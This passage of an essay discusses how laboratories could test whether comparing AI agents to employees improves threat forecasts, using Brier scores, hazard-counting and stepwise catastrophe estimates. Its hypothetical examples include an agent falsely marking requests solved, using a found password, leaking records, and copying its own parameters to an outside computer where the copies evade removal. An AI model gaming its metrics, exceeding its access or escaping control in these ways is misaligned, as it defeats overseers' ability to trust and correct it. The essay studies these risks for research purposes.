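Another problem is that members of the facts-only group may think of an analogy themselves. The experiments on invented creatures suggest that people asked about an intelligent agent may well picture a person. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), 300 people made a series of choices and predicted what GPT-4o would choose, so that the researchers could estimate how far people projected their own choices onto the model. A laboratory could run a similar check by asking forecasters what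 they would do in the agent's position. If the facts-only group's forecasts closely match those answers, its members were already using a human analogy, and the test will understate what the employee briefing adds.

Researchers could do a trial run with language models, since testing each briefing on hundreds of copies is inexpensive. But the models' training data may include the arguments for and against popular analogies, and a briefing that improves a model's predictions might not improve a person's.

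### Scoring five predictions

Suppose a laboratory tests the employee analogy with five experiments on a simulated customer-database agent. One group of forecasters reads only the facts, and another also reads the analogy. The table shows each group's average forecast, with the squared error in brackets. An outcome of 1 means the event happened.

| Event | Outcome | Facts only | With the analogy | Gain |
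|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent marks unsolved requests as solved when scored on the number solved | 1 | 0.5 (0.25) | 0.8 (0.04) | 0.21 |
| It sends records to a stranger who simply asks | 0 | 0.4 (0.16) | 0.3 (0.09) | 0.07 |
| It breaks more rules when its instructions leave gaps | 1 | 0.5 (0.25) | 0.7 (0.09) | 0.16 |
| Its good record continues when it receives wider access | 0 | 0.4 (0.16) | 0.6 (0.36) | −0.20 |
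| It uses a password it happens to find in a customer's file | 0 | 0.4 (0.16) | 0.2 (0.04) | 0.12 |
| Average | | 0.196 | 0.124 | 0.072 |

The averages in the last row are Brier scores, so lower is better for both groups. The analogy reduced the average by more than a third, but it made one forecast worse, the one about probation. A company that adopted the analogy because of its average score might then rely on it when making decisions about probation.

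Five questions are also too few to rule out luck. The gains have a standard deviation of about 0.16, so the average gain has a standard error of 0.16/√5, or about 0.072. This is the typical amount the average would vary by chance from one set of five questions to another. The observed average gain is about one standard error from zero, and an analogy with no value would often produce a gain at least that large.

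Researchers usually want a gain of at least two standard errors. With the same average and the same spread, that would take about 20 questions, since

0.072 ÷ (0.16 ÷ √20) ≈ 2

Even with 20 questions, a laboratory would miss a true gain of exactly 0.072 about half the time, because chance would push the measured gain below two standard errors. It would need about 40 questions for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain.

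The questions also have to be independent. Forty questions about one agent might all depend on the same quirk of its training, and then we would learn little more from them than from a handful. Using several agents from different developers would be better. Recruiting more forecasters would make each group's average steadier but could not make up for too few experiments.

### Judging a whole threat model

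A Brier score covers only the questions someone thought to ask. An analogy might leave those forecasts unchanged and still be valuable because it suggests a hazard nobody had listed, or it might improve forecasts of hazards that don't matter. To test its effect on a threat model, we therefore also need to measure how many real and false hazards it adds and whether it leads to better decisions.

Suppose several teams write threat models for the same simulated company, some with the employee analogy and some without, and the laboratory then tests every hazard they list. Teams without the analogy list eight hazards on average, four of them real. Teams with it list fourteen, six of them real. The analogy has added two real hazards and four false ones. If a false hazard takes a day to check, four extra days of work are worthwhile for finding two ways of losing customer records, but not for finding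 two trivial hazards. The laboratory should therefore also estimate how much harm each real hazard could do. A hazard that doesn't appear in testing may still be real, especially if it is rare.

Hazards that every team missed are the hardest to count, but we can estimate their number by adapting a method ecologists use to estimate how many animals live in a forest. Suppose one team finds six real hazards and another finds five, and three appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all hazards, there are ten in total. Together the teams found eight, so they missed about two.

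This calculation assumes that the teams search independently. Two teams that both picture the agent as an employee will tend to find the same hazards and miss the same ones, so their lists will overlap more and the estimate of undiscovered hazards will be too low. Structured imagination makes this likely even when the teams never meet. The laboratory should therefore use teams that started from different sources and treat the estimate as a minimum.

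The laboratory could test whether the analogy changes decisions by giving each team's threat model to a manager who doesn't know which briefing the team read. Each manager would choose three safeguards, and the laboratory would run the simulated company with them and count the leaked records. If teams with the analogy found more hazards but their managers chose the same safeguards as the other managers, finding the extra hazards would have made no practical difference. The analogy might even do harm if, for example, a manager alarmed by the word "insider" spent the budget on background checks for staff and left the agent's outgoing mail unfiltered.

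### Catastrophes that nobody can score

None of these methods can directly test a forecast of a catastrophe that has never happened. If one person puts the annual risk of some disaster at 1 per cent and another puts it at 0.1 per cent, twenty years without a disaster would favour the lower estimate by only about 1.2 to 1. We would learn more if the disaster happened, but too late to prevent it.

Choosing a reference class doesn't solve the problem, because the choice can largely determine the answer. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for the risk from AI with superhuman general abilities, though he accepted that such a system would in a real sense be unprecedented. The starting probability of human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the class and how he interpreted it. *AI existential risk probabilities are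 too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that, without a suitable class, governments should not base policy on such estimates, though it doesn't object to them as academic work.

Researchers can score experts on a substitute question, such as what their colleagues believe. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts for the probability that digital minds will exist by 2040, and asked them to predict their own group's median answer. Experts in philosophy, science and social science predicted a median of 33.2 per cent on average, and the actual median was 35 per cent. This accuracy doesn't show that the forecast itself is right, because a group can predict its own opinions well and still be wrong about the world.

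It is more useful to divide the route to a catastrophe into steps and test the early ones. For example, a threat model might say that an agent copies its parameters to an outside computer, that the copies keep running there, that nobody manages to remove them for a month, and that they then cause damage on a large scale. The probability of the whole sequence is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

where each p is the probability of a step given that the earlier ones have happened. With values of 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, P is 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. A laboratory could test the first step in a simulated network. If agents copied themselves in 2 per cent of trials instead of 20, the estimate would fall to 1 in 50,000.

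The laboratory has to measure each later step among the agents that completed the earlier ones. An agent that can copy itself is probably better than average at keeping the copies running, so a test on ordinary agents would underestimate p₂. Nobody can safely test the last step at full scale. If informed people put p₄ anywhere from 0.001 to 0.5, the final estimate varies by a factor of 500, however well we know the other probabilities.

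If an analogy correctly predicts the steps of a threat model that researchers can test, that is some reason to trust its predictions about later steps, but only if those steps depend on the same causes. Suppose the employee comparison correctly predicts when agents will copy files they have no permission to move. It might then be a reasonable guide to other thefts by a single agent with access. It would still be almost no help in predicting whether a thousand copies of that agent would act together afterwards, because the copies, unlike employees, share the same parameters.
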